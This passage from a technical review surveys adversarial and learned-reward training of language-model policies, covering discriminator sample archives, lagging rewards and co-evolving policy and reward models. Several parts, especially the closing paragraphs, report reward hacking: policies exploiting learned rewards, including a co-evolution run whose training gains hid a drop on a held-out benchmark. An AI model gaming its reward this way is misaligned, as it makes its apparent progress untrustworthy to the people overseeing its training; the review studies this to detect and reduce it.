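Fanconi and colleagues' store holds only the 50 most recent batches. If each policy step adds one batch, that covers an eighth of the 400-step run, and the store loses all examples of an exploit that disappears for longer than that. The store also keeps good and bad solutions regardless of difficulty. Beigi and colleagues choose the hard cases, which is closer to selecting strong opponents.

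Stored text can't react as a stored player can, but this matters less here than in tic-tac-toe because the discriminator only has to score an answer. A more important difference is that these stores protect only the discriminator, which faces outputs from old policies. The policy never has to satisfy old discriminators. Beigi and colleagues come closest to changing this by training their Hacker against a slowly moving average of the Auditor's past weights.

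Fanconi and colleagues' other two measures, taking several discriminator steps per policy step and clipping, have no counterpart in a hall of fame. The first is a standard GAN technique. The second limits how much one judgement can count, as scoring games by wins and losses does automatically.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested the effect of an archive on its own. They used the same kind of student–teacher training as Chi and colleagues, but replaced half of each discriminator batch with stored comparisons from recent students. The total number of comparisons stayed the same, and the student still learned only from its own new answers. Across two students, three judge models and four benchmarks, average gains over training without the archive were between 1 and 2 percentage points.

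The discriminator was also steadier with the archive of stored samples. Its accuracy on new student answers fell below chance six times without the archive and once with it. Below-chance accuracy means that the discriminator preferred the student's answers to the teacher's more often than not. The gains are small, but this comparison can show that the archive caused them.

Stored samples also make the reward lag behind the policy. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time, the current student 20%, and the recent students whose samples are stored 50%. If all the discriminator's student samples come from the current student, it ideally scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77. If half come from the store, the gap is 2.01, so a single snapshot of the student affects the reward less.

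Suppose the student now gives A 80% of the time, while the store still averages 50%. Both answers should now earn the same reward, but the mixture contains A only 65% of the time, so A's reward is still 0.77 higher and training pushes the student past 80%. The error fades as new samples replace old ones. Ma and colleagues therefore prove an advantage only for cases where the store reduces random error by more than the bias it adds.

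The discriminator proposed by Finn and colleagues could avoid this bias. They note that robotics researchers usually keep old samples because new ones are hard to collect, and that *q*(τ) can then be the average probability of τ under the past policies. The formula accounts for where the samples came from, so the best reward remains the same.

An archive can also hold good examples. *AIRL-S* (2025) stores correct solutions and uses them as reference data for the discriminator. It adds new correct solutions during training, so this reference data can improve, but only because an outside check determines which answers are correct.

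### The costs of a moving reward

Updating the reward brings back relativism, because the same score may later go to a much better answer or a worse one. In Fanconi and colleagues' runs, the learned reward could rise, or the discriminator's accuracy could fall towards 50%, without any lasting improvement in correct answers. An accuracy of 50% may mean that the policy has become as good as the expert or that the discriminator has stopped working, and only a separate test can distinguish the two.

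A reward can become useless when the policy succeeds. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) reports that as the policy approached the expert's level, its critic could only guess, and the resulting noise made training unstable. In a GAN, learning should stop at this point, but in policy training, rescaling scores within each group can magnify the noise. The solution was to show the critic an expert answer alongside the policy's and let it declare a tie. Allowing ties proved crucial to performance.

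Other systems restrict how much can change at once. *ARCO* (2026) trains the policy on final outcomes alone for the first few epochs, so that the learned scores can improve before the policy is trained on them. It also penalises both models for moving away from their starting versions. *EvoLM* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics but keeps the judge that applies them fixed. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) abandons the adversarial game because it is unstable and sensitive to settings, and instead limits the size of each change to the reward.

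Training a reward model alongside the policy does not ensure variety. *rePIRL* (2026) does this for reasoning. Its early runs were unstable, and adding corrected versions of the policy's own solutions to the expert data made training steadier. After two epochs of maths training, however, the policy's entropy had fallen from about 0.80 to 0.11, close to the 0.12 reached with RLOO, a standard method.

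An update can correct an error only if something outside the policy and reward model reveals it. In the music study this reference was a collection of songs, and for Chi and colleagues it was another model's answers. *Cooper* (2025), which trains the two models together and reports less reward hacking, still depends on an external language model for its updates. If the reference contains an error, nothing trains the discriminator to penalise it. The discriminator may also penalise a good answer that is unlike anything in the reference.

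The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) raises the risk that the pair may even settle on an exploit that is harder to notice. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports a failure that only an outside test revealed. Its policy and reward learned together on 311 programming problems for up to six rounds. By the sixth round, the policy passed 70% of its training problems, its best result. But it scored 77% on HumanEval, a separate set of problems, which was lower than before training. The policy had also drifted steadily away from the starting model, which the paper treats as stronger evidence than the difference in scores. With so few training problems, ordinary overfitting could have contributed to the decline.
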